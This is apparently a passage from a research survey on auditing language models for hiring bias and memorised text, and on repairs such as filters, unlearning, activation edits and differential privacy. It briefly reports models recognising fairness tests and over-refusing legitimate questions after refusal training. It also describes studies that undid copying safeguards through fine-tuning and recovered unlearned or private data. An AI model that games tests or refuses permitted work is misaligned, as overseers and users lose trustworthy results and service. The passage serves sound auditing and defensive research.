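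Carrasco Farré thinks this explains why earlier studies of gender bias contradicted each other. It probably explains some of the disagreement, since an audit with many nursing jobs could find that a model favours women, and one with many driving jobs could find that it favours men. But it can't explain all of it, because Gao and colleagues used the same kinds of jobs for all their models, and GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men while most later models favoured women. According to Bot Mutiny, the PNAS results also varied between models, and stating a person's gender did not always have the same effect as giving a name.

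Like Bommasani and colleagues, Carrasco Farré wants audits to test each occupation separately. That would take far more data, since 98 occupations at 3,900 pairs each come to more than 380,000 pairs for each model. An auditor can generate that many invented CVs, but writing realistic ones for every occupation is much harder.

### Test prompts and real users

Most of these audits use short, artificial prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran told the models to return only a number, and turned off reasoning where they could. A company's hiring software might instead let the model reason and pass its decision to another program. Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear difference when the models submitted decisions through a software function. But when they let two models reason before rating job applicants, the small advantage for Black names almost disappeared. They describe the reasoning test as exploratory,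 and it covered only hiring.

Real users also differ from the candidates in these tests because the model responds to them directly. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits of how a model judges someone else from audits of how it treats the person using it. A model might give a woman and a man the same score as job applicants, yet suggest assertive tactics to one and cautious tactics to the other when they ask for help negotiating a salary. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) reports on a Harvard and MIT study of 86,000 AI responses in which salary advice for the same job candidate differed by gender. Abeliuk and colleagues argue that a good result in one kind of audit can't substitute for the other kind.

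Chatbots increasingly keep information from earlier conversations. A user who once mentions their religion or a diagnosis may get different answers weeks later, without repeating it. An audit that starts a new conversation for every prompt measures only how such a detail affects answers in the same conversation.

A one-off prompt can also exaggerate bias. Abeliuk and colleagues mention research in which models struggled to infer users' social characteristics from realistic conversations. An audit that begins a prompt with "I am a woman" gives the model information it might not otherwise have. Tonneau and colleagues found that the choice of cue also matters.

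One-off prompts are therefore useful for testing whether a particular cue changes an answer, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often real users get worse treatment, which would take records of actual use. Bommasani and colleagues could study real screening decisions only because pymetrics gave them its data, and the PNAS study did not follow anyone through an actual job search.

Abeliuk and colleagues suggest several ways to make tests more realistic. Auditors can keep the request the same while varying cues that people actually use, combine cues such as a name and a stated identity, and continue the conversation over several turns. They can also measure the content and tone of an answer as well as any number in it. Measuring more things raises the chance of finding a difference by luck, so the researchers recommend choosing the measures in advance.

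### What auditors need to publish

Other researchers can repeat an audit only if they know exactly what the auditor did. Vohra and Ravikiran released their prompts, code and raw responses. An auditor also needs to report the model's exact version, its settings and the date of the audit, since companies can change a service without changing its name.

Raw responses let readers check for mistakes like the one with the weaker applications. For a paired test, the number of discordant pairs in each direction is more useful than the gap alone, because readers can use it to calculate the power. Results for each job and the smallest gap the audit could have detected also help. Vohra and Ravikiran would require several question formats, a planted disparity, and a check that every subgroup in the analysis received equally strong applications. These demands seem reasonable, and the last takes almost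 no extra work.

If an auditor publishes every test case, developers may train later models on those cases, intentionally or not, and the models may then recognise the test. The auditor could reduce this risk by publishing the method and the cases already used, then writing new cases for the next round.

Auditors need to test again after each update, which also costs money. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer queries. It trains two small stand-in models that match the answers collected so far. One makes the gap between groups as large as those answers allow, and the other makes it as small as they allow. The auditor then queries the real model on the texts where the two differ most.

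They tested this on a hate-speech detector they had deliberately biased, measuring how much better it ranked comments about one group than comments about another. Their method estimated the gap to within 0.02 after an average of 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling balanced across groups. The saving was smaller on GPT-4.1-mini, which they had not altered. There, the method needed 340 queries instead of 1,748 to estimate a gap in how well the model identified people's professions from their biographies. The method needs a large collection of texts with known correct answers and group labels, so it suits tasks like these better than open-ended advice.

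## Finding the cause and repairing a released model

An audit can show that a chatbot reproduces a page of a novel, or that a hiring model changes its answer when only the applicant's name changes, without revealing the cause. Anyone repairing the model needs more information, but can investigate only what the developer lets them see. The changes they can make also depend on where the model runs.

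### What each level of access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes "outside-the-box" access as well as black-box access (outputs only) and white-box access (the model's internals). Outside-the-box access covers the training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor can have white-box access without it. For example, anyone can download the weights of Llama 3.1, but Meta has not published the model's training data.

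Casper and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on outputs. A model accepts too many inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they miss rare failures. Outputs come from the whole service, so an auditor can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. Outputs also give little information about how to fix a fault. The main repair they allow is to train the model on the failures the auditor found, which can correct those cases without fixing the underlying problem.

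One of their examples is a chatbot that may tell liberal and conservative users what each wants to hear. An auditor who sees only outputs can look for flattery in the answers, while one who has the activations can also test whether a classifier can use them to distinguish the two groups of users. If it can't, that is better evidence against this bias than many unbiased answers would be. However, Hai and Li's work on probes showed that a classifier may also fail because the sample was too small.

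Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. An auditor can't determine how a model behaves from its training data or training code alone. Developers can train very different models on the same data, so a dataset full of sexist job advertisements is a reason to test a hiring model, but it doesn't prove that the model favours men. Auditors need the finished model to find out how it behaves, and Cen and Alur compare testing its outputs to crash-testing a car.

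They also list practical merits. The developer keeps its trade secrets, and the auditor can test situations that have not yet come up, including before release. The same test works on different models and costs little to repeat. Finally, human recruiters can misreport how they would judge a set of CVs, while Cen and Alur consider a model's answers guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice. That last claim is too strong, because the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit recognised undisguised fairness tests, and Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model to pass them.

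The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Cen and Alur accept that outputs are not always enough. They doubt that auditors often need access to the whole training process, because nobody can design a new audit for every system, and wider access risks leaks. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their tests on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or work on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do. The case for more access is fairly clear for repairs, since even Cen and Alur say that testing outputs doesn't necessarily show a developer what to correct.

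### One copied page and one hiring decision

Suppose a chatbot has reproduced a page of a novel, and a hiring model has said yes to Emily and no to Lakisha on the same CV. Each level of access answers different questions about them:

| Access | The copied page | The hiring decision |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Did the model memorise the page? | Does the name change the answer, and how often across many CVs? |
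| Weights and activations | Is the page still in the model behind a filter or refusal? | Does the model's internal signal for race affect the answer? |
| Training data, code and internal tests | Which source did the text come from, and how many copies were there? | Which data or training stage might have caused the gap, and did the developer know? |

A long, distinctive copy of the page is enough to show that the model memorised it. It is harder to confirm that the developer's announced fix removed the page from the model. The auditor's prompt may stop working only because the service refuses the request or blocks the answer. An auditor with the weights can run the model without the service's filters and measure the probability of the passage directly. With the training data, the auditor could then find out whether the text came from a pirated book or from a site that quotes it, and so which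 files to delete.

For the hiring decision, the auditor should first repeat both requests to check whether the model's answers are stable, and then test many more pairs. Asking the model to explain itself is not much help. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

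With white-box access, the auditor can suppress the model's internal signal for race and submit the CV again. If the answer changes, the signal probably influenced it. The training data can suggest where the association came from, but proving it would usually require training a second model without the suspect data. Internal records can show whether the developer knew about the gap and released the model anyway, which no test of the model can show.

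### Filters that block copied text

The simplest repair for memorisation is to check the model's output without changing its weights. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a strict version to see how well this could work. Before the model adds a token, their filter checks whether it would complete a run of words found in the training data. If so, the filter rules it out and the model picks another. A compact index makes the check fast. For an 800-gigabyte dataset, an index of the runs that occurred more than once took up 1.6 gigabytes.

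The filter blocked exact copies, but the model still produced close ones. It misspelled a word, moved a space or wrote "&" for "and", and then continued the memorised passage. In unfiltered output, counting both close and exact copies found up to twice as many memorised passages as counting exact copies alone, although Ippolito and colleagues warn that their measure of closeness can overcount or undercount. They found the same weakness in GitHub's Copilot, a commercial product that suggests computer code. Its option to block suggestions that matched public code let through a well-known function whose variable names were in French.

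A looser filter would catch more of these copies but also block more legitimate text. Paraphrases are even harder to catch. *ISACL* (2025) describes a detector that looks for signs of copying in a model's internal states, and it was less accurate on paraphrased passages than on literal ones.

Filters are still worth having. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that they trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro further, which undid its tendency to avoid quoting books, but a filter still stopped some of the copying. The model sometimes returned an empty response with a notice naming the book it would have recited. The researchers infer that Google keeps copies of the books in the system that serves the model. This is plausible because the notice also gave positions in the text, but the system may need only an index.

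### Training a model to refuse

Developers also train models not to recite. Liu and colleagues could test the effect of this on Llama 3.1 405B because Meta published the weights from before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. They measured how much of each book appeared in the model's output in runs of at least five matching words. The original version reached 92%, while the assistant version produced between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book. After the assistant version was trained further on novels by a different author, the figure rose to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

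The novels used in the further training did not contain the copied text, so it must already have been in the weights. Other public-domain novels had a similar effect on the tested models, while machine-written stories had very little. Counting five-word matches is a generous standard, and in the main experiments about three quarters of the matched words were in runs of fewer than ten. But the longest copied runs exceeded 460 words, which can't be coincidence. Before the further training, GPT-4o never copied more than 26 words in a row.

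Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *CopyShield*, compared three repairs on the same model, an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. The first trains a small second model on the protected books and subtracts its predictions from those of the main model, which makes memorised words less likely. The second trains the main model to prefer refusing over copying. The third uses a classifier that reads the activations before the model answers and substitutes a refusal if it detects copying. They gave the model 200 openings from the books and measured the average share of each continuation that it copied:

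| Repair | Average share copied | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | |
| Subtracting a second model's predictions | 19.2–20.3% | Almost none |
| Training to refuse | 0.2% | 58% of answers to factual questions became repetitive |
| Classifier on activations | 2.9% | Refused 84% of questions about scenes in the books |

The repair with the fewest side effects left most of the copying in place. The other two repairs nearly stopped it, but many users would find the repaired model annoying. On a second model, Mistral 7B, training to refuse made only 10–14% of answers repetitive, so the damage varies a good deal between models.

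This experiment's results may not hold for a large commercial model. The original Llama had hardly memorised the five public-domain novels, so Alshehyari and colleagues first made it memorise them by training it on the books 20 times. Text that a model has memorised from thousands of web pages may be harder to suppress.

### Unlearning and retraining

Unlearning means changing a model's weights to remove the influence of chosen data. Ideally, the result is the model the developer would have had without that data. Retraining from scratch would produce it, but is so expensive that most methods only aim for something close. A common method runs training in reverse, adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less probable.

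*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) sets out three standard measures. The first is how closely the model continues a deleted passage, and the second is how well it answers questions about the content. The third uses membership inference. It takes the AUC of a test that tries to tell the deleted texts from unseen ones, and compares the unlearned model with a retrained one:

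(AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

If the AUC is 0.60 for the unlearned model and 0.50 for the retrained one, the score is 0.2. A good method scores close to zero. A score far from zero in either direction means the model still treats the deleted text differently from text it has never seen. This measure needs a retrained model, and unlearning is meant to avoid retraining, so researchers can use it on small models more easily than developers can on large ones.

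A model can do well on the first measure and still hold the data. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that had apparently forgotten a set of postcodes. It no longer gave them as answers, but its output probabilities still pointed to them, and the researchers recovered 97%. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) argues that most evaluations use clean, direct questions and don't test whether a more determined user could extract the information.

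Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether a model can recover text it has unlearned. In one experiment, they made a model memorise text from a Harry Potter novel and then unlearn it. After light further training on general information about the characters, with no text from the novels, the model again produced passages word for word. In another, they asked an unlearned model which character campaigns for house-elves, and it answered "Emily". After training on excerpts that left out Hermione Granger's name, it answered correctly.

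As with Llama 3.1 405B, the new training text did not contain the answer, so unlearning had hidden the information without removing it. Recovery succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning but became harder the further the unlearning went. However, further unlearning can also make the model less useful. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which unlearning text similar to the rest of the training data did severe damage. The survey also cites evidence that unlearned knowledge can return when someone compresses the model by storing its weights less precisely. People routinely do this to run models on cheaper hardware, so they could recover the knowledge without meaning to.

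A model may retain much of a text even after it stops reproducing it exactly. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), unlearning cut exact matches with a set of stories to zero and greatly reduced similarity in style and content. But the researchers suspected that the model still retained something of the stories and had changed how it told them. They say unlearning reduces legal risk but does not guarantee compliance.

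Unlearning is therefore a reasonable way to make accidental copying rarer, especially if the developer controls who can train the model further, but it is a poor basis for promising that a person's data is gone. To make that promise, the developer has to delete the data, including near-copies and quotations elsewhere in the dataset, and then retrain. Retraining produces a new model, so the old audit results no longer apply.

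### Repairing bias after release

A company that uses someone else's hiring model usually can't change the weights, so the obvious repair is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions. In simple tests like those in earlier research, the instructions kept the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates below two percentage points in four open-weight models. When the researchers made the task more realistic by adding an employer's name, location and description of its culture, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11 with the same instructions. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

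All the gaps favoured Black candidates, in line with Gao and colleagues' finding that most later models had reversed the older bias. Karvonen and Marks tested whether the employer's language about diversity was responsible, but removing it made little difference. The gap disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, but it returned when the researchers added that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. An employer could hardly have predicted this, and would have to test its own prompt to find out.

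Other studies found similar results. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* tested the effect of telling five models to disregard the candidate's name and gender. Without the instruction, women scored 0.16 points higher than men on a ten-point scale. The instruction reduced the difference by about 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, which tested older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, found that neither a statement about diversity nor a request for reasons reliably reduced bias, although asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

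Removing the name works better, at least in a test. In the Japanese study, it removed nearly all of the gap between men and women, as expected when the male and female versions of each CV differed only in the name. Real CVs contain other clues to a candidate's sex or race. When Karvonen and Marks took the names off CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network, the models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges over those from Georgetown and Emory. Removing names can also cause new problems. In the Japanese study, GPT-4o refused 42% of requests when a placeholder replaced the name.

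Someone with white-box access can change how the model processes race and gender. Karvonen and Marks ran each model on simple invented cases that differed in the person's race, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, a pattern of activity that tracks race. When the model later reads a real CV, the edit moves every activation to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

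v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction (scaled to length 1), v·u measures how far the activation lies along u, and b is the midpoint. If the two groups average 1 and 3 along u, b is 2, and an activation at 3.4 moves to 2. The rest of the activation stays the same. Setting the value to zero is cruder and stopped some of the models from giving usable answers.

The researchers applied the edit to race and gender at every layer of four open-weight models. The gaps fell below 1 point in most tests and below 2.5 points in all of them. The edit also reduced the gaps caused by college membership, although they had built it from cases unrelated to colleges. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B.

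This is the most convincing repair in these hiring studies, but its tests were fairly narrow. They covered only Black and White candidates and only men and women, and the realistic tests used CVs from information technology. The repair also can't correct a hiring criterion that is itself unfair.

Further training might also work, though Karvonen and Marks suggest it without testing it. It can overshoot, as may have happened after GPT-3.5-turbo, and Törnberg's contrasting results for names and dialect suggest that it can also miss some cues. The follow-up audit after any repair should therefore include cues that the repair did not target.

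### Open weights and hosted models

A hosted model runs on the developer's servers or a partner company's, and users send it requests. The developer can add a filter, change the hidden instructions, replace the weights or shut the model down, and the change reaches every user of the service at once. Users can edit their own prompts and remove names from CVs, but they can't edit the model's activations, and they have to wait for the developer to make any of these changes.

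Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model holds a complete copy. If an auditor finds a memorised phone number, the developer can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but has no technical way to change or delete copies already downloaded. Some users will never hear of the correction, and anyone who wants the phone number will keep the old version. A filter doesn't solve this, because it is a separate program that a user can leave out. Refusal training and unlearning change the weights themselves, but experiments by Liu and Hu and their colleagues show that further training can reverse much of their effect.

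With open weights, an employer can apply an edit meant to reduce bias, like Karvonen and Marks's, to its own copy of the model without asking the developer. Outside researchers can also check whether the edit works. However, it protects only people who apply to employers that use it.

Some companies let customers change a hosted model by training a private version of it. Liu and colleagues used such services to extract memorised books from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer can still check the outputs of customised versions, restrict what customers may train on, or close the service, but can do none of these things for a copy of Llama on someone's own computer.

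## Limiting memorisation in training and planting tests for it

Developers can't recall published weights, so they have a strong reason to limit memorisation during training. The main methods are removing duplicate text, diluting or reordering sensitive text, leaving some tokens out of the training loss, and training with differential privacy. Removing duplicates takes little compute and can even improve the model. Only differential privacy provides a mathematical guarantee, but it still makes models much worse. Developers can also plant random strings in the training data, which gives later audits a fair comparison that outsiders usually lack.

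### Removing duplicates

Web datasets contain a lot of repeated text. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. Each repeat trains the model again to predict the same words. When models trained on such data wrote text without a prompt, over 1% of their output was copied word for word from the training data. Removing the duplicates made models output memorised text ten times less often. Training also took fewer steps to reach the same or better accuracy, so the main drawback is the computing needed to find the duplicates.

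The benefit of deduplicating training data depends on how thorough the developer is. Developers can drop whole documents that closely resemble another document or, more strictly, delete any run of 50 tokens that occurs more than once. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirms that both methods reduce memorisation, but argues that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some duplicates. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that coarse deduplication of Pythia's training data only slightly reduced the total amount of memorised text researchers could extract, and that the models trained on the deduplicated data output memorised text more often.

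Removing duplicate documents also leaves passages that recur across different pages. GPT-2 still memorised text after OpenAI had removed duplicate documents from its training data. Deduplication probably can't bring the number of copies close to one for a famous novel quoted on thousands of websites.

### Diluting sensitive text and moving it earlier

Repeated text in ordinary training data also differs from rare text in other ways. It may be simpler, for example, which makes it hard to tell whether repetition caused a model to memorise it. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *HUBBLE* by inserting texts into the training data a random number of times.

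Their eight main models have 1 billion or 8 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of English web text. For each of the four combinations, the team trained a standard model and a second one on the same data with extra texts inserted. These included book passages, Wikipedia excerpts, biographies, chat logs and benchmark questions. The researchers first removed matching documents from the original data, then randomly assigned each text to appear between 0 and 256 times. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller dataset, and the models trained with them did as well on general tests as the standard ones.

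For nearly every kind of text, the 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than the one trained on 100 billion when the number of copies was the same. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the dataset, and they recommend diluting sensitive text by training on more data. However, training on five times as much data takes about five times as much computing. The experiment also added other text while keeping the number of copies fixed, whereas a developer who collects five times as many web pages will also collect more copies of a popular novel. Dilution should therefore work better for a private record that appears on a single page. Larger models also reduce some of the benefit, since those with 8 billion weights memorised texts after fewer repeats than those with 1 billion.

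To study timing, the team trained six more models with 1 billion weights, inserting the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, show that models can forget such texts once the repeats stop. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more of them than when they were spread over the whole run. The researchers so suggest putting sensitive text early in training. This takes almost no extra effort, but the developer has to know which texts are sensitive, and could often leave them out instead.

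How many repeats create a risk depends on what an attacker already knows. With 16 copies of a biography in the smaller dataset, the larger model could identify a missing personal detail almost every time if the attacker supplied the rest of the biography. It did much worse when given only the name. Models trained on paraphrased biographies also revealed personal details, so rewording doesn't remove the risk.

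How many repetitions it takes to detect memorisation also depends on the measure. A comparison of losses showed memorisation of Wikipedia passages repeated four times, while a test of word-for-word copying showed none until there were 16 copies. These exact numbers probably won't carry over to commercial models, which train on far more text. Llama 3, for example, used 15 trillion tokens.

### Leaving tokens out of the training loss

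Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the model's loss on every token. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, propose ignoring some of the tokens. Their "goldfish loss" still gives the model the complete text as input, but measures its error on only part of it:

loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(token i, given all earlier tokens)

Gᵢ is 1 for a token that counts towards the loss and 0 for one that is skipped, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. Training never teaches the model to predict the skipped tokens. When the model later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to predict them without that training, and a wrong prediction usually makes the rest of the text diverge from the original.

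If the method skipped different tokens in each copy of a passage, the model would eventually learn all of it. The method therefore uses the preceding 13 tokens to determine whether to skip the next one, so identical copies have the same gaps.

The researchers illustrate the effect with a model that gives each memorised token a probability of 0.999, so it recites 256 tokens without a mistake 77% of the time. If training skipped a third of the tokens and the model gives each of those a probability of 0.95, the figure falls to about 1%.

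In a deliberately extreme test, Llama 2 7B was trained on the same 100 Wikipedia articles 100 times. With ordinary training, it memorised 84 of them word for word. When training skipped one token in four, it memorised none, although its output still overlapped with the articles more than the output of a model not trained on them.

Later work suggests that the method also works on larger models and with fewer skipped tokens. *Democratizing AI* (2025) skipped half the tokens during further training of models with 70 billion and 405 billion weights on chosen texts. The models reproduced these texts exactly about as rarely as comparison texts left out of the further training. Exact copying rose slightly in the larger model, probably because it had memorised the skipped tokens in its original training. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) skipped only 2% of tokens. After 128 repeats, an ordinary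 model with 8 billion weights reproduced most test passages almost perfectly, while overlap scores for models trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The main drawback is that a model that skips a quarter of the tokens learns less from the same amount of text. Hans and colleagues found that it catches up if it trains on enough extra text. Benchmark scores hardly changed in their tests, and *Positional Fragility in LLMs* also found no loss in performance.

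The method offers much less protection for short secrets. In the researchers' example, the chance of reciting 16 tokens falls only from 98% to 75%. If training skips 2% of tokens, a ten-token phone number has only about an 18% chance of containing a skipped one, and someone could find a single missing digit by trying 0 through 9. Membership tests still work on these models, only slightly less accurately than before.

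### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can change the trained model. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives the standard definition, which compares two datasets that differ in a single record. For any set of possible training results, the probability of getting a result in that set with one dataset must be at most e^ε times the probability with the other, plus δ. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how strict the limit is, and δ is a tiny extra allowance. If both are zero, the record makes no difference. If δ is zero, an ε of 1 means the record can change any probability by a factor of at most 2.7, and an ε of 2 by a factor of at most 7.4.

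To train a model this way, developers change the usual algorithm in two places. At each step, the algorithm computes how each example would change the weights. The private version first shrinks, or "clips", any change above a fixed size, so that no single example can have a large effect. It then adds random noise to the combined change to hide each example's remaining effect. The noise also obscures what the model is supposed to learn, so developers combine very many examples in each step to make the noise relatively small.

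### What a given epsilon rules out

It is hard to tell from epsilon alone how much protection a model offers. Che and colleagues translate epsilon into limits on two things an auditor might measure. One is counterfactual memorisation, the average change in a score between 0 and 1 when a record replaces another in the training data. Measuring it directly takes a lot of computation. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) used 400 models, comparing accuracy on each text between those that had trained on it and those that hadn't.

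The limit is easiest to see with a yes-or-no test of the trained model. Suppose the test answers "yes" with probability a if the record was in the training data and with probability b if another record took its place. Ignoring δ, the guarantee requires a ≤ e^ε × b. It applies to the answer "no" as well, so 1 − b ≤ e^ε × (1 − a). The largest difference between a and b that satisfies both conditions is

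(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2)

An epsilon of 2 allows a test that returns "yes" 88% of the time when the record is in the training data and 12% of the time when it isn't, a difference of 76 percentage points.

The other limit is on extraction. If an attacker could guess a secret with probability κ without the record in the training data, access to the private model raises the chance to at most e^ε × κ, again ignoring δ. The table gives both limits, using a secret that a guesser would get right once in a million tries:

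| Epsilon | Cap on counterfactual memorisation | Highest chance of extracting the secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 2.7 in a million |
| 2 | 0.76 | 7.4 in a million |
| 5 | 0.987 | 148 in a million |
| 8 | above 0.999 | about 3,000 in a million, or 0.3% |

At an epsilon of 8, the cap on counterfactual memorisation rules out almost nothing, so a membership test might work nearly perfectly. The secret is still hard to extract because it was so hard to guess before training. A four-digit PIN gets much less protection, since a single guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, and at the same epsilon the upper limit on the chance of extracting it is about 30%.

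The guarantee also covers only one record at a time. If a secret appears in k records, the extraction limit grows to e^(kε) × κ. At an epsilon of 2, two copies of the one-in-a-million secret raise the limit from 7.4 to about 55 in a million. With seven copies, the formula gives a number above 1, so it no longer limits extraction. Private training therefore works best on deduplicated data.

These are worst-case limits, and actual leakage can be far lower. Che and colleagues privately fine-tuned a small version of Pythia with epsilons from 0.05 to 16 and up to eight copies of each planted text. They found no measurable memorisation and extracted nothing. Without private training, the memorisation score rose from 0.007 with one copy to 0.552 with eight. They point out that most of these results don't test the theory, because a result of zero can't contradict a limit close to 1.

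### The present cost of private training

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion weights, trained from the start with differential privacy at an epsilon of at most 2. Each training step combined about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. At its release, it was the largest open-weight model trained this way, and researchers were still using it as their privately pretrained model in September and November 2026.

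The developers compared it with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without privacy, and with the largest GPT-2, which dates from 2019. These are the percentages of correct answers on three tests:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
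| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's developers say that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe.

The developers found no memorisation in the privately trained model when they prompted it with 50-token prefixes from about a million training passages, even counting approximate matches. Every Gemma model trained without privacy had memorised some text. The formal guarantee is narrower than this result may suggest, because it covers a single 1,024-token sequence and treats repeats as separate sequences. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, although most sources repeated each document fewer than three times. The guarantee is also weaker for a phone number that appears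 on several web pages.

Private training can also keep a model from learning rare public facts. Such a fact may appear in only one record, just like a private detail, and the algorithm treats both the same way. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles newer than its original training data. They then had it write articles on the same topics and used another language model to check the claims. On AI topics, 37.7% of claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at an epsilon of 16, and 31.6% at an epsilon of 8. The model had scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so the strictest setting seems to have cancelled the benefit of the new articles.

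The difference at an epsilon of 16 could be due to chance, but people who checked a sample of the claims also found the private model less accurate. Private models made false statements about what they hadn't learned, which is more worrying than leaving it out. A fact had to recur several times before a private model learned it. Private pretraining did more damage, and VaultGemma was clearly less accurate than the other Gemma models.

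Developers can limit the drawbacks of differential privacy by pretraining a model normally and applying the technique only in fine-tuning. This protects only the fine-tuning data, and VaultGemma's developers warn that the approach can create a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised personal details from the web.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* makes a different objection to private training. Private training protects against an attacker who has the weights, but users of a hosted chatbot see only its outputs, so the developer accepts the drawbacks of more protection than the service needs. This objection is reasonable for a hosted model whose weights stay secret, but it doesn't apply to open-weight models, where the attacker has the weights.

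### Secrets repeated in fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune models on their own records, where the same customer's details may appear many times. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026), Noor, Lyu and Jiang measured how many times such details must be repeated before someone can extract them. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to a fine-tuning dataset, repeating each one between 1 and 50 times. They then gave the model the text before each detail and checked whether its answer contained the detail.

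The share of details that could be extracted varied widely between models. Without any privacy measure, the researchers extracted 47% of the details repeated five times from Gemma 2 2B and 88% of those repeated ten times. For Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 16% and 64%. For Gemma 3 1B, they extracted almost nothing at ten repeats but 62% at 50. They confirmed that repetition was the cause by retraining Gemma 2 with the same 50 details at different frequencies. The share they could extract rose from zero with one copy to 36% with five and 98% with 50.

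VaultGemma revealed 46% of the details that were repeated 50 times. Its differentially private pretraining gave no guarantee for data added later. Private fine-tuning has a similar limit, since its guarantee doesn't cover data used in earlier training.

Private training combines clipping with noise, and the team also tested clipping alone. Clipping takes little compute and often delayed extraction, but it did not reliably prevent it. The researchers extracted every detail repeated 50 times from Llama, and 83% from Gemma 3, which was more than without clipping. When they added noise at an epsilon of 5, they extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts across the four models. Sampling ten answers for each detail didn't change this. The theory gives no useful guarantee for 50 copies at that epsilon, so private training again did much better than its formal limit, though a more determined attacker might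 still succeed.

The protection made the models less accurate. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy was 81% with clipping alone and 47% with noise. VaultGemma's fell from 64% to 32%, about the same as guessing at random among three possible answers. Gemma 2's fell less, from 86% to 74%. A company could reasonably accept Gemma 2's loss to protect medical records, but the fine-tuned VaultGemma would be useless for this task.

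### Canaries and exposure

A canary is a random string that a developer plants in the training data so that its memorisation can be measured later. Suppose the developer picks one code at random from 2^20 candidates, about a million, and puts it in a training sentence. After training, the developer uses the model to compute the probability of every candidate in that sentence and ranks them. The result is called exposure:

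exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

If the planted code ranks first, its exposure is 20 − 0 = 20 bits. If it ranks 1,024th, its exposure is 20 − 10 = 10 bits. Exposure can reveal partial memorisation even if the model never outputs the code.

Choosing the code at random also provides the null distribution. If the model has learned nothing about the planted code, the code is equally likely to have any rank among the 2^20 candidates, so its chance of ranking in the top 1,024 is one in 1,024. An exposure of at least 10 bits would therefore occur by luck about once in a thousand audits, and 20 bits about once in a million.

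An outsider testing for a published novel can't make this calculation because they have no comparison texts this closely matched. A canary's unused candidates have the same format, and the developer could just as easily have picked any of them. The choice also doesn't affect what other people write.

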